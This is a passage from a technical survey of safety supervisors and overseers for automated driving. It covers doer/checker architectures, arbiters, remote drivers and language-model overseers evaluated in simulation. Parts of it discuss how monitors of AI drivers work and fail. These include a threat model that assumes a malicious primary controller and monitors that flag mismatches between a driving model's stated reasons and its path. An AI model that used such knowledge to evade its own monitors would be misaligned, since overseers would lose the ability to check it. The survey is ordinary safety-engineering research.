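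Törngren and colleagues' proposed safety supervisor puts the checker and the fallback controller in one channel. Its takeover rules are meant to keep this channel and the nominal channel from reacting separately to the same hazard. When the estimated risk over the next few seconds passes a threshold, the nominal channel should start a safety manoeuvre. The supervisor takes over only if it detects a critical fault or if that manoeuvre doesn't begin. In the truck example, a supervisor that detects the truck at 56 m could wait at most 1.75 seconds.

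Törngren and colleagues suggest that a supervisor that fails silently should send a "live signal" to the nominal channel, which takes the car to a minimal risk condition if the signal disappears. This is cheaper than building a second supervisor, but Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) warn in *Command Override Anti-Pattern for autonomous system safety* that a timer in the computer may keep sending such signals after much of the software has crashed or begun to produce wrong results. Törngren and colleagues therefore also require the supervisor to detect its own errors, though this helps only with errors that its self-test covers.

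### The doer must not overrule the checker

Koopman and colleagues call the primary controller the "doer". The doer/checker pattern is attractive because only the checker needs the most rigorous engineering, and the doer can be as complex as its makers like. This holds only if the doer can never overrule the checker.

Designers have a reason to break that rule, because a simple checker forbids some actions that are safe. It may, for instance, keep a wide margin around obstacles to simplify its calculations, and so keep the car out of an alley barely wider than the car. If the checker accepted the doer's report that the alley is safe, the car could proceed, but a malfunctioning doer could send the same report when a truck is in the way. Koopman and colleagues see two sound options: accept that the car can't use the alley, or build a more capable checker and verify the added complexity.

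They also propose testing any such design by assuming that the doer is malicious, knows every detail of the system and tries to cause the worst possible harm. If the doer could succeed, it is relevant to safety and needs to be engineered accordingly. The test also reveals gaps in the checker. For example, if the checker covers collisions but not red lights, safety at red lights still depends on the doer.

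The industry group The Autonomous compared candidate designs in a late 2023 report. According to Fraunhofer's *Safetronic 2024* (2024), its working group judged them on availability, reliability, scalability, simplicity, cybersecurity and the safety of the intended function, meaning freedom from hazards that arise without any fault. The group rated designs that combine a doer, a checker and a fallback as the most suitable. It named making the subsystems independent enough to guard against common-cause failures as a key challenge. The criteria were qualitative, so the ranking rests on expert judgement rather than measured failures. TTTech Auto, which founded The Autonomous, also has an interest in the result because it analyses safety architectures for clients and promotes Kopetz's design.

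### A remote driver above the onboard checks

*Connected Dependability Cage Approach for Safe Automated Driving* (Aniculaesei, Aslam et al., 2023) combines onboard monitors with a person in a remote command centre to oversee an automated parcel-delivery vehicle. One monitor calculates a zone covering the vehicle's braking path, which grows with speed and bends with the steering angle, and checks it for obstacles with lidar. Another measures the sharpness of camera images to detect a blocked lens. Either monitor can trigger an emergency stop, but only a safety driver can release it.

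The vehicle would brake and wait behind the stopped truck, because it cannot yet steer around an obstacle after an emergency stop. The remote driver could then drive it manually or select "limited autonomous driving", in which the vehicle moves more slowly and the monitor checks a smaller zone. In the project's delivery scenario, this mode lets the vehicle pass through a narrow stretch of road where the normal zone would be too wide.

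If the command centre doesn't respond in time, the vehicle stays where it is, which avoids a collision with the truck but blocks the lane. A wrong decision by the remote driver is more dangerous. Shrinking the zone weakens the checker on the basis of a person's judgement, much as the override that Koopman and colleagues criticise weakens it on the basis of the doer's. The remote driver's judgement and the display it relies on therefore become safety-critical. The lower speed reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

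On a test track, Aniculaesei and colleagues drove a full-size vehicle toward a stationary obstacle at about 5 to 20 km/h. After they had tuned the monitor, the vehicle always stopped at least 1 m short of the obstacle, and it also drove several laps without an unnecessary stop. This shows that the mechanism works at low speed, but a car braking at 4 m/s² from 20 km/h needs only 3.9 m to stop, compared with 24.5 m in the truck example. They tested the human part of the system on the track only in separate pieces and left moving obstacles for later work.

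### Ranked agents and orchestrators

A designer can also rank the agents and let the highest-ranking one that objects decide. Al Shukairi and Cardoso (2023), in *ML-MAS*, ranked a rule-based agent above a driving network. An *orchestrator* passes data and commands between the components. Twenty times per simulated second, it collects the network's command, reduces more than 50,000 lidar points to the 12 most relevant, and sends those points to the agent. If they match one of seven situations, such as an obstacle crossing close in front, the agent's command replaces the network's. The agent can also have the orchestrator repeat a command for a set number of frames, during which neither the agent nor the network can change it, even if the scene changes.

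On 36 simulated routes, collisions fell from 0.394 to 0.12 per kilometre with a network called LAV, and the agent supplied 8.1 percent of the commands. With a second network, TransFuser, the car completed more of its routes (98.2 percent, up from 85.9), but its infraction score worsened from 51.0 to 48.9 percent (higher is better). Al Shukairi and Cardoso had written most of the rules after watching LAV's mistakes, which may explain why the rules suited TransFuser less well. The simulator paused for every computation, so the results don't show what would happen if the agent responded late.

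The agent would not save the car in the truck example. It uses lidar points only up to 8 m ahead, and stopping from 14 m/s within that distance requires braking at more than 12 m/s², which ordinary tyres cannot deliver. Its top rank makes no difference if it detects the truck too late. If it detects nothing, the orchestrator carries out the network's command.

Some orchestrators call a specialist only when needed, as *AutoAgent0* does with its VLM. This saves computing time, but another component must first detect the problem. If a truck is missing from the data that trigger the call, the specialist never runs. A specialist that responds late or not at all is easier to handle than one that was never called, because the orchestrator can start braking while it waits.

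### The four-agent framework of August 2026

Azarafza, Ehteshami Bejnordi and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Orchestration with the Common-Sense Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs for Autonomous Driving*, use four agents that work in parallel. They rank the agents with the car industry's safety integrity levels, which run from A to D, with D the strictest. Each agent recommends a speed, a steering correction and whether to stop, and attaches a confidence score. The arbiter multiplies that score by two fixed numbers, a base weight and a multiplier for rank:

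| Agent | Level | Task | Base weight × rank multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | D | Collision risk and driving rules | 2.5 × 2.0 = 5.0 |
| Situation | C | Whether conditions are within the operational design domain | 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 |
| Planning | B | Target speed and turns | 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44 |
| Behavior | A | Smoothness and comfort | 0.8 × 1.0 = 0.8 |

At equal confidence, the Safety agent outweighs the other three combined, whose weights total 4.49. An agent that wins a conflict has its weight multiplied by 1.3.

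The framework gives the Safety and Situation agents a veto. If either recommends a stop with enough confidence, the car stops immediately, whatever the other agents recommend. Averaging the recommended speeds by weight could fail in an emergency. Suppose all the agents are fully confident, and the Safety agent recommends 0 m/s for the truck while the others recommend 14. Even with the bonus that raises the Safety agent's weight to 6.5, the average is 5.7 m/s, so the car slows down but still hits the truck. The drawback of the veto is that a confident mistake by either agent also stops the car.

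The Safety agent classifies a time to collision below 1.5 seconds as an emergency and one below 3 seconds as a warning. At 14 m/s, these times correspond to distances of 21 m and 42 m. The car needs at least 24.5 m to stop, so it would have to start braking at the warning stage.

The Safety agent could also fail to send a recommendation. If the arbiter treats a missing recommendation as zero confidence, the agent's weight drops to zero and the others decide without it, with only the Situation agent's veto left. A fault in the shared perception layer would be worse, because all four agents receive the same processed description of the scene. If that description omits the truck, they all miss it, and no ranking of the agents can correct the error.

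Large language models helped design the system but take no part in the driving. Anthropic's Claude produced more than a thousand driving rules, and Azarafza and colleagues built about 100 of them, such as slowing down in heavy rain, into the Safety agent. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reviewed driving logs and suggested changes to the reward used to train the steering controller for curves.

The reported measurements concern only that reward. Azarafza and colleagues compared four versions of it in the CARLA simulator, each over 1,000 training episodes. After the first round of changes, the controller no longer completed any episode successfully. After the third round, the median lane error over the last 200 episodes was 0.063, compared with 0.073 to 0.078 for the earlier versions. This suggests that a language model can help tune a steering controller, but it doesn't show whether the arbiter works. The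 results include no collision rates, no comparison with a car that lacks the four agents and no test in which those agents were made to disagree. Azarafza and colleagues describe the veto as compliant with level D, but they assigned the levels themselves, with advice from a language model.

### Why sound overseers can conflict

Overseers can disagree even when none of them is wrong. Suppose the tyres can provide a total acceleration of 7 m/s². One overseer demands braking at 6 m/s² to stop behind a truck, and another demands a swerve with a sideways acceleration of 5 m/s². Either manoeuvre is possible alone, but together they need √(6² + 5²) = about 7.8 m/s², so the car skids because each overseer assumed that it could use all the grip.

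A veto can be correct and still create a hazard. Kim and colleagues give the example of a household robot carrying a hot pan when a child walks toward its path. A rule against hot objects near children rejects the plan, and the robot freezes, still holding the pan. They propose that the rule instead set a minimum distance from the child, such as 1 m for a hot object rather than the usual 0.3 m. The action gate can enforce that distance while the robot puts the pan down somewhere else. A car that stops in a tunnel because one overseer has detected a fault creates a similar hazard.

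*A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2017) deals with such conflicts by giving each component a contract. The contract states what the component assumes about the others and what it guarantees if those assumptions hold. The next component can use that guarantee as one of its own assumptions, so an engineer can prove the safety of the whole system from the contracts.

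One example is a small rover that must never run out of power. A planning component chooses where to go, and a navigation component steers. When the battery runs low, the planner's fallback controller sends the rover back to the charging station it passed most recently, assuming that the return trip will take little more energy than the trip out from that station did. Navigation can guarantee this only by retracing the recorded path, which its normal controller doesn't do, so both components must switch to their fallback controllers together. If only the planner switched, it would be right to send the rover back but would rely on an energy limit that navigation wasn't guaranteeing.

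The planner orders the return when the battery level B meets this condition:

B ≤ E_step + E_turn + E_back + (1 + ε) × E_out

E_step is the most energy that one more planning step could use, E_turn is the energy needed to turn round, E_back is the energy needed to undo that extra step, and E_out is the energy used since the rover last passed a charging station, whether or not it recharged there. The margin ε allows for errors on the way back. In simulation, the rover turned back with 29.07 of its 100 units of charge and reached the station with 0.07 left. The researchers set ε to zero because the simulation had no errors, but a return trip that used 1 percent more energy would have stranded the rover. Their proof also assumes that obstacles don't move and that the rover can stop instantly, which a car cannot do.

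### The arbiter as a single point of failure

In most of these designs, every command passes through the arbiter. If the arbiter fails to switch to the fallback controller, the checker's correct verdict and the fallback controller's correct path have no effect. Adding overseers doesn't fix this, because they all depend on the same arbiter.

Kopetz's design therefore uses two identical arbiters. The receivers in the brakes and steering choose between the arbiters' outputs with a simple protocol, so they make a small part of the decision. The second arbiter protects against a broken chip but not against programming errors, because identical units contain the same ones. To deal with this, Drago and colleagues assume that the arbiter is simple enough for engineers to verify completely, and they model it as failing only by going silent, never by sending a wrong command. This assumption is reasonable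 for a unit that only reads approvals and forwards a path, but harder to defend for one that weighs confidence scores or processes lidar data.

Even a simple arbiter can carry out an unchecked path if a faulty primary controller sends a safe path to the checker and a different one to the arbiter. To prevent this, the arbiters in the version that Drago and colleagues model send the path they received back to the checker, which compares it with its own copy.

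TTTech Auto used model checking, an automated search through every state of a model, to explore the possible combinations of failures, and reports that the architecture is safe. In the model, the primary controller, the checker and the fallback controller could send any messages when they failed, which comes close to the malicious doer of Koopman and colleagues. But the arbiters could fail only in limited ways, so the result depends on building arbiters that fail only in those ways.

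## What can language-model agents do as overseers of driving?

Most of the overseers described so far apply fixed rules, which makes them fast and formally verifiable but limits them to situations their designers foresaw. A collision rule can stop the car behind a broken-down truck, but the car then waits until somebody moves the truck. A vision-language model might recognise that the truck has broken down and that the car should drive around it.

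### What fixed rules miss

*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) tests driving networks in unfamiliar situations, using 100 pairs of short routes in the CARLA simulator. The routes in each pair share the same location and traffic, but one includes something that driving networks don't normally encounter in CARLA, such as hay bales across the whole road or an animal where a pedestrian would usually cross. Across seven trained driving networks, the success rate was on average 22.8 percent lower on the unfamiliar routes.

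Some of these failures began with objects that the networks didn't recognise. TransFuser++ drove into large obstacles that were clearly visible in its lidar data, because its detector missed them. When a wall with a photograph of a road on it blocked the way, the four strongest driving systems fell from near-perfect scores to zero. A language model is one possible remedy, and another is the lidar detector of Bansal and colleagues, which reports upright surfaces in the road without identifying them.

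Other scenes are harder to interpret from geometry. A billboard may show a stop sign, or a truck may carry traffic lights that aren't connected to anything. Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, cite both as documented ways of fooling self-driving perception. The car can measure every distance correctly in these scenes and still stop for a sign or light that doesn't control traffic. Sometimes the car identifies an obstacle correctly but has no rule for getting past it.

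A result from Gerstenecker and colleagues suggests that such scenes may not need a language model. Their rule-based driver, which received exact information about the scene from the simulator, succeeded on 97.0 percent of the familiar routes and 95.3 percent of the unfamiliar ones. They had extended its rules to cover the new scenarios, so the result shows that ordinary code is enough when somebody has anticipated the situation and the sensors are right, not that rules written in advance would handle new scenarios. Exact information alone was not enough for PlanT 2.0, a trained planner that also receives true object positions, which fell from 85.0 percent on familiar routes to 58.0 percent on unfamiliar ones.

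Building a language model into the driving system didn't solve the problem either. SimLingo, which drives with a vision-language model, fell from 79.3 to 55.0 percent. When pedestrians walked along its lane, it collided in 87 percent of cases, and its text output often described a car or cyclist that wasn't there.

### How AutoAgent0 divides the work

*AutoAgent0* leaves the driver unchanged and puts the VLM outside it, behind a rule-based checker. The checker needs an accurate list of obstacles, which the first part of the system tries to produce. A detector from BridgeDrive, another driving network, supplies the objects, and the system uses lidar and radar returns to correct their positions. An optional module looks for objects with too few lidar returns to support them and clusters of returns that match no object. If such a mismatch persists, the VLM receives a camera image with the spot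 marked and answers "keep", "drop" or "uncertain". The car keeps driving during the review, and the system ignores answers that arrive too late.

The checker then scores each path that the driving network proposes:

score = C × A × P × (5T + 5E + 2L) / 12

C is 0 if the checker predicts a collision and 1 otherwise. A is 1 if the path ends in a driving or parking lane, 0.5 if it ends on the shoulder and 0 if it ends off the road. P is 0 if the path leaves too little time to avoid a pedestrian. The three terms in the brackets, T, E and L, can partly offset each other. T is 1 if the path keeps enough time to collision, E measures progress along the route from 0 to 1, and L is 1 if the path ends within 1.5 m of a lane's centre.

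A path passes if it scores at least 0.43. Standing still in a clear lane scores 7/12, or 0.58, so it passes. If two of the bracketed terms are zero, the score is at most 5/12, or 0.42, so the path fails. But a path that makes good progress in its lane passes even if it leaves too little time to avoid another vehicle, provided the checker predicts no collision. With SparseDriveV2, the main driving network in the tests, the checker compares only the end of the path with the map, so it could approve a path that crosses a pavement on the way.

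Under this formula, a path that ends on the shoulder, more than 1.5 m from the centre of the nearest lane, scores at most 0.5 × 10/12 = 0.42. The checker therefore rejects it, although the shoulder is often the best place for a faulty car to stop.

When every path from the driving network fails, the VLM chooses from its library of fifteen manoeuvres. Five are braking, waiting, creeping forward, backing straight up and making a three-point turn. The other ten are left and right versions of swerving, changing lane, reversing at an angle, passing through the next lane, and reversing before passing. The VLM describes the blockage in a sentence, picks an escape direction and names up to five manoeuvres, each with a probability.

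Ordinary code then generates several versions of the more likely manoeuvres, with different speeds and sideways distances. The checker scores them by the same formula, and the best one that passes goes to the controller. If none passes, the VLM receives the reasons and tries again without the type of manoeuvre that just failed. After three failed calls, the car brakes. Nothing checks this final braking, which could be dangerous if a truck is close behind.

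Suppose the car in the truck example has stopped in time, but the network keeps proposing to drive straight on. The VLM chooses to pass in the left lane. If an oncoming car is about to enter the path, the checker rejects every version of the pass, and the VLM can choose to wait instead. But from a standstill, the checker tests for collisions with vehicles only over the next 1.5 seconds, while the pass takes about six. An oncoming car 60 m away and travelling at 14 m/s would arrive after about four seconds, so the checker wouldn't reject the pass because of it. Safety would then depend on separate guards that monitor the manoeuvre and can interrupt it.

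### How much the drivers improved

*AutoAgent0* ran three driving networks on the Fail2Drive routes with and without this system, using Anthropic's Opus 5 as the VLM.

| Success rate | Familiar routes: alone | Familiar routes: overseen | Unfamiliar routes: alone | Unfamiliar routes: overseen | Average: alone | Average: overseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 36.3% | 69.0% | 27.6% | 69.0% | 32.0% | 69.0% |
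| SparseDriveV2 | 74.0% | 85.7% | 52.7% | 81.0% | 63.4% | 83.4% |
| BridgeDrive | 95.0% | 95.3% | 75.0% | 85.3% | 85.0% | 90.3% |

The weakest driver improved most, and the improvements were larger on unfamiliar routes. Most of the newly successful routes had previously ended in collisions, and collisions with pedestrians and animals almost disappeared. Average driving scores also rose, from 45.8 to 68.8 for UniAD, from 66.5 to 80.0 for SparseDriveV2, and from 86.8 to 88.7 for BridgeDrive.

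Better sensing probably explains part of this. UniAD and SparseDriveV2 drive with cameras alone, while their overseers also have lidar, radar and BridgeDrive's detector. The researchers added two modules to that detector, for pedestrians and stationary obstacles, and trained them on several thousand CARLA frames. No experiment isolates what the extra sensors and detection contribute. BridgeDrive alone reached 85.0 percent, slightly better than SparseDriveV2 with all the overseers, including BridgeDrive's detector. TFv6, a newer relative of TransFuser++, reached 82.0 percent without any overseer.

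BridgeDrive already uses lidar, so its gain of 5.3 points is a fairer guide to what oversight can add to a good driver, though that comparison still includes the two extra modules.

In a second set of tests, the overseers used BridgeDrive's detector without the new modules. These tests ran on NavSafe-∞, a photorealistic simulator benchmark with 280 safety-critical scenarios. Success rose from 27.7 to 60.5 percent for a network called LTF, from 21.0 to 52.3 for DiffusionDrive and from 48.8 to 63.6 for SparseDriveV2. The new modules can't account for those gains, although the detector still could. The ride also became rougher, with SparseDriveV2's comfort score falling from 93.4 to 76.0. In scenarios based on crashes with pedestrians and other vulnerable road users, SparseDriveV2's success rate rose by only 6.7 points, to 50.0 percent.

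### What the language model contributes

*AutoAgent0* tested where the improvement came from by changing what happened after the checker rejected every normal path, while keeping SparseDriveV2, the corrected obstacle list and the checker the same.

| Response when no normal path passes | Success rate | Collisions per route | Successful recoveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 74.0% | 0.050 | – |
| Random manoeuvre | 73.0% | 0.210 | 52.7% |
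| VLM picks a manoeuvre with standard settings | 77.0% | 0.125 | 61.7% |
| VLM picks, code searches for the best settings | 77.3% | 0.200 | 62.5% |
| Same, with up to three tries but no feedback | 77.3% | 0.125 | 63.5% |
| Same, with up to three tries and the checker's feedback | 83.4% | 0.145 | 67.4% |

SparseDriveV2 alone succeeded on 63.4 percent of routes. The checker, the better obstacle list and plain braking raised this by 10.6 points, without the VLM choosing any manoeuvres. Recovery added another 9.4 points, for a total gain of 20.

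Choosing a manoeuvre at random scored slightly worse than braking and caused four times as many collisions, so a library of manoeuvres does not help unless the choice is based on the scene. The VLM based its choice on the scene, but its first choice scored only three points higher than braking. Feedback gave the largest gain, beating plain retries by 6.1 points with the same limit of three calls.

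The reason feedback helped is less clear. The version with feedback also ruled out the type of manoeuvre that had just failed, whereas plain retries could repeat it. Some of the 6.1 points may come from the VLM having to try a different type of manoeuvre rather than from its using the reasons. Testing a version that ruled out failed types of manoeuvre but withheld the reasons would separate the two effects.

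Every version that tried to get past the blockage also led to collisions more often than braking did, even though the checker had to approve the recovery paths. This is consistent with the gaps in the checker's scoring.

The choice of VLM made a modest difference. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model that ran locally, had a success rate of 80.5 percent and 0.210 collisions per route. Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both had a success rate of 83.4 percent, with 0.145 and 0.125 collisions per route, respectively. GPT-6 Astra also had the highest driving score, 82.6, compared with 80.0 for Opus 5 and 78.3 for Qwen.

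The models handled one blocked road differently. Qwen misjudged the motion of the vehicle ahead and which side had room to pass. It crept forward, swerved left, crept forward again, hit something and ran out of time. Opus 5 tried to pass on the right and failed, so it reversed to make room and then passed. GPT-6 Astra at first wrongly judged that the vehicle was moving, but it braked and waited, which left enough distance to correct the mistake. It then detected that the vehicle was still there and passed on the right. This supports making the cautious manoeuvres the default when a VLM is unsure, though a single example can't show how often that would help.

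The simulator paused during each of these decisions, so the car never had to travel while the VLM worked out its answer.

### Keeping several plans open for a slow model

Sinha and colleagues' older method, AESOP, addresses that delay by splitting the overseer into a fast detector of unusual scenes and a slow language model that decides what to do about them.

The detector turns a description of the scene into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that places similar descriptions close together. It compares the new embedding e with stored embeddings eᵢ from normal operation. In the simplest version, the anomaly score is:

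s = −maxᵢ (eᵢ · e) / (‖eᵢ‖ ‖e‖)

The fraction measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction. The score is near −1 if the vehicle has met something almost identical before, and it rises as the scene becomes less familiar. In the main tests, 95 percent of the stored normal scenes scored below the alarm threshold. About one normal scene in twenty would raise an alarm, so an alarm alone doesn't mean danger. An alarm starts the language model, which either lets the vehicle continue or picks one of several recovery plans.

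While the language model works out its answer, the motion planner keeps the recovery plans possible. If the answer can take up to 1.5 seconds, the planner computes one route to each recovery area and requires all the routes to begin with the same 1.5 seconds of commands. The vehicle carries out these shared commands while it waits, usually slowing down, and can still take any of the routes when the answer arrives. A car, for example, might slow enough that it could either stop in its lane or turn into a side street.

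Sinha and colleagues prove that the vehicle will respect its physical and safety limits and reach the area the language model chose, provided that at least one recovery plan exists at the start and the model's answer arrives within the time limit. The proof doesn't cover whether the choice was sensible.

In 500 simulated scenarios, a delivery drone using the whole method reached the chosen area every time. The success rate was 23 percent for a planner that kept recovery plans but ignored the delay, and 15 percent for one that began planning only after detecting danger. The assumed delay of 1.5 seconds was optimistic for the best model of the time. In a later hardware test, GPT-4 took an average of 18.9 seconds when it reasoned step by step.

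A separate test measured the quality of the decisions using written descriptions of an air taxi's surroundings. When it reasoned step by step, GPT-4 intervened in 89 percent of the dangerous cases and 10 percent of the harmless ones.

The driving experiments tested only whether AESOP could recognise unusual scenes in CARLA, and it never drove a car. A detector built on embeddings from Mistral, a model with seven billion parameters, caught 95 percent of the unusual scenes and raised false alarms in 5 percent of normal ones. GPT-4, when asked directly, caught 74 percent and raised false alarms in 19 percent. The Mistral detector had an advantage, because the simulator gave it correct object lists while GPT-4 relied on the output of an object detector. An embedding detector that used camera images directly was more fragile. Its false alarm rate rose from 5 to 57 percent when its stored examples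 came only from other routes, because it treated ordinary new streets as anomalies. When *AutoAgent0* adapted the full method to driving, the overseen car did worse than the driving network alone.

### Reasoning about traffic without a language model

Janssen, Braat and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World*, also pair a driving network with a slower reasoning system, but they leave out the VLM because it can respond late or hallucinate. Their overseer stores the scene in a *knowledge graph*, a database of objects and the relations between them, such as "in front of" or "on this lane". It then applies rules to work out what the scene means, and higher-priority rules override lower-priority ones. For example, the car normally has the right of way at a junction, but loses it when an ambulance is within 20 m of the junction or about to enter it.

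The overseer turns these conclusions into numbers on a map of risk. Risk peaks at each vehicle and pedestrian and falls smoothly with distance. How high it peaks and how far it spreads depend on the vehicle or pedestrian's type and risk level. If the car loses its right of way, the risk in the junction rises from 0 to as much as 4. The overseer adds up the risks at each point along the path that TransFuser++ proposes. If the total exceeds 0.7 at any point, a conventional planner takes over and searches for a route through the low-risk areas.

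In each of the test's 160 simulated runs, a car or an ambulance ran a red light. TransFuser++ alone hit that vehicle in 48 runs, and the combined system hit it in five. However, the combined system hit a tree or fence in seven other runs, all at the same junction, because the conventional planner set sharper turns than the system's car could make. Total collisions therefore fell from 48 to 12, or by 75 percent. Janssen and colleagues report a reduction of 89 percent, which counts only collisions with vehicles. TFv6 alone had eight collisions with vehicles and none with trees or fences. Retraining or replacing the driver would thus have worked at least as well here, and nobody tested whether the overseer would improve TFv6.

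The simulator also gave the system the speed and lane of other vehicles and identified the emergency vehicles, help that a real car would lack. Even with this help, the software ran slower than real time. The path from TransFuser++ covers only 12.5 m, while a car braking from 14 m/s at 4 m/s² needs almost twice that distance. A longer path would give the overseer earlier warning.

Still, the test shows that fixed rules can handle some matters of meaning, such as giving way to an ambulance, if somebody has written the rule and the perception system can identify the ambulance. The rules are also easier to inspect than a VLM's judgement.

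### Comparing a driver's stated reasons with its path

Some new driving models generate a text description of the next maneuver and the reason for it before producing a path. NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5, for instance, might describe a lane change to the left and give slow traffic ahead as the reason. An overseer could treat this text as the plan and raise an alarm if the path doesn't match it.

Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, tested the idea on 150 explanations and paths from Alpamayo 1.5. Human reviewers first checked the explanations and judged 50 of them unreliable. In 43 of these, the explanation claimed something that the camera images didn't support, such as a vehicle ahead that was really in the next lane. Explanations for following another vehicle were reliable in 40 of 52 cases, but those for changing lanes were reliable in only 16 of 42. Of the 100 reliable explanations,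 26 didn't match the path.

The researchers then compared three automatic monitors on those 100 cases. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which is high only if a monitor finds most of the mismatches and most of its alarms are correct.

The simplest monitor used fixed rules to translate phrases in the explanation and movements in the path into a common list of actions, then compared the two. Its F1 score was 0.38, and it found nine of the 26 mismatches. The second monitor gave a language model the explanation and the path's coordinates, and scored between 0.56 and 0.62, depending on the model. The third also gave the model the path's position relative to the lane, and scored between 0.65 and 0.82. The best version, which used Anthropic's Opus 5.5, found 21 mismatches and raised four false alarms.

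Lane data helped because a bend in the road can look like a change of direction. In one case, the model explained that it would move slightly left to avoid a rubbish bin, but the path ended 6.58 m to the right of the car's original heading because the road curved right. Relative to the lane, the car had moved from 0.96 m right of the centre to 0.54 m left of it, as the model had explained. A small model with lane data, which comes from a simple geometric calculation, scored 0.71, higher than the larger Opus 5.5 without it at 0.61.

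A mismatch between a path and its explanation is a useful warning of danger but a poor reason to brake. Nine of the 100 paths were unsafe. The best monitor flagged seven of them but also 18 of the 91 safe ones, so only 28 percent of its alarms were for unsafe paths. The other two unsafe paths matched their explanations, and a monitor that looks for mismatches should not be expected to catch such cases. If a driver fails to detect a truck, explains that the road is clear and then hits the truck, the path matches the explanation.

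Speed is another limit, since Alpamayo produces a new path every tenth of a second. The language model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash typically took 3.75 seconds to judge a path when given lane data. Jev 1.14, a model that selects an answer without writing text, took about a tenth of a second, but its F1 score was only 0.65. Yu and colleagues ran all of these monitors on recordings after people had removed the unreliable explanations, which a car would need to screen out itself.

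The model's reasoning text must also influence how it drives. Yu and colleagues cite results from a benchmark, VLADriveBench, in which Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning influenced its actions but the reasoning of another driving model, ORION, did not. A match between ORION's text and its path would therefore offer little assurance.

### Which jobs to give a language model

The evidence best supports using language-model agents to choose a way past a blockage. A wrong first choice matters less when the car is already stationary, and ordinary code can turn the choice into a path that a checker can reject. The extra collisions in *AutoAgent0* suggest that its checker isn't yet strict enough for this job. It should test the whole path against the map and monitor for oncoming traffic throughout the manoeuvre.

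The evidence is weaker for using a language model to assess whether an unusual scene is dangerous, because AESOP's results come from old models, written scenes and a drone. Its detector does suggest a sensible way to divide the work, in which a small, fast model flags unfamiliar scenes and a larger one assesses whether they matter. Language models are also suited to checking a driver's explanations, provided an alarm triggers only a minor response, such as recording the case for engineers or requesting a new path.

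A language model shouldn't be able to delete obstacles from the checker's list, though the optional review in *AutoAgent0* allows it. Wrongly keeping a false obstacle makes the car brake unnecessarily, but if the model deletes a real one, the checker may approve a path straight into it. Letting the model add obstacles but never remove them would prevent such deletions, but would also cause more unnecessary stops.

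Fixed rules should continue to measure distances, predict collisions and trigger emergency braking. They should also make the final decision on whether a path may reach the controls, because a VLM that could approve its own manoeuvre would be a second unchecked driver. They can also handle known traffic rules, as the ambulance test shows. None of the experiments shows better results from giving a language model any of these jobs.

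## Does oversight prevent crashes, or does it mainly make the car stop?

A checker that must approve every path can prevent crashes just by keeping the car from moving. In a small staged test, the lidar checkers of Bansal and colleagues prevented every collision but often left the car stopped. With larger tests, researchers can count both the crashes an overseer prevents and the trips it leaves unfinished.

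### Fewer collisions, but fewer arrivals

*AutoAgent0* added its overseers to the driving network SparseDriveV2 step by step and tested them on the Fail2Drive routes. A route succeeds only if the car arrives within 180 simulated seconds without a collision or traffic violation, so crashes and stalls both count as failures. The driving score is route progress reduced by a penalty for each infraction.

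| SparseDriveV2 with | Driving score | Success rate | Collisions per route |
|---|---|---|---|
| No overseer | 66.5 | 63.4% | 0.445 |
| Rule-based checker | 69.1 | 60.0% | 0.095 |
| Checker and corrected obstacle list | 76.0 | 74.0% | 0.050 |
| Checker, corrected list and recovery manoeuvres | 80.0 | 83.4% | 0.145 |
| Same, with exact scene data from the simulator | 81.4 | 90.3% | 0.110 |

Over 200 routes, the checker alone reduced collisions from about 89 to 19, but it also reduced successful routes from about 127 to 120. It mostly turned crashes into stalled trips, and it stopped a few cars that would otherwise have arrived.

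Correcting the obstacle list made the car brake for more of the real obstacles and fewer of the imaginary ones, so making the car safer doesn't have to mean it makes less progress.

Recovery manoeuvres produced about 19 more successes per 200 routes than braking alone, but also about 19 more collisions. The driving score still rose from 76.0 to 80.0, so the score alone does not show the increase in collisions. Giving the car exact scene data from the simulator raised success further, but it still collided more than twice as often as with braking alone. Better perception would therefore not remove all the added risk of manoeuvring around an obstacle.

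The checker's strictness also affects how many cars collide and how many run out of time. *AutoAgent0* tested its usual threshold of 0.43 and five others on 34 routes. At 0.43, there were two collisions and two cars ran out of time. At 0.60, where a path fails whenever it leaves too little time to avoid another vehicle, there was one collision and eight cars ran out of time. At 0.84, where nearly any shortcoming is enough to reject a path, there were no collisions, but 12 cars ran out of time.

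These counts are small, so differences of a few collisions may be chance. For example, collisions rose from two to five when the threshold was raised from 0.43 to 0.45, although a slightly stricter checker should not cause more collisions.

### Why six other overseers lowered the success rate

*AutoAgent0* also compared its system with six other overseers on 160 routes. One uses Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formulas for safe distances, and requests braking when the car gets too close to something. Two use model predictive control (MPC), which repeatedly computes the best sequence of commands for the next few seconds. One of these changes only the speed, and the other also steers. The uncertainty monitor slows the car when the network's candidate paths have similar scores. The last two adapt AESOP, Sinha and colleagues' method, which keeps several plans open while a language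 model decides. One of them can also use the manoeuvre library.

| SparseDriveV2 with | Success: familiar routes | Success: unfamiliar routes | Success: average | Driving score: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No overseer | 75.0% | 52.5% | 63.8% | 66.7 |
| RSS | 66.2% | 45.0% | 55.6% | 69.5 |
| MPC, speed only | 55.0% | 42.5% | 48.8% | 67.7 |
| MPC, speed and steering | 65.0% | 47.5% | 56.3% | 62.7 |
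| Uncertainty monitor | 60.0% | 32.5% | 46.3% | 67.6 |
| AESOP | 52.5% | 45.0% | 48.8% | 51.0 |
| AESOP with manoeuvre library | 62.5% | 60.0% | 61.3% | 62.6 |
| *AutoAgent0* | 82.5% | 85.0% | 83.8% | 80.7 |

All six lowered the average success rate. In one recorded run, the speed-only MPC braked for an obstacle, stayed behind it and ran out of time, while *AutoAgent0* passed it on the left. But AESOP with the manoeuvre library did better than the unaided driver on unfamiliar routes.

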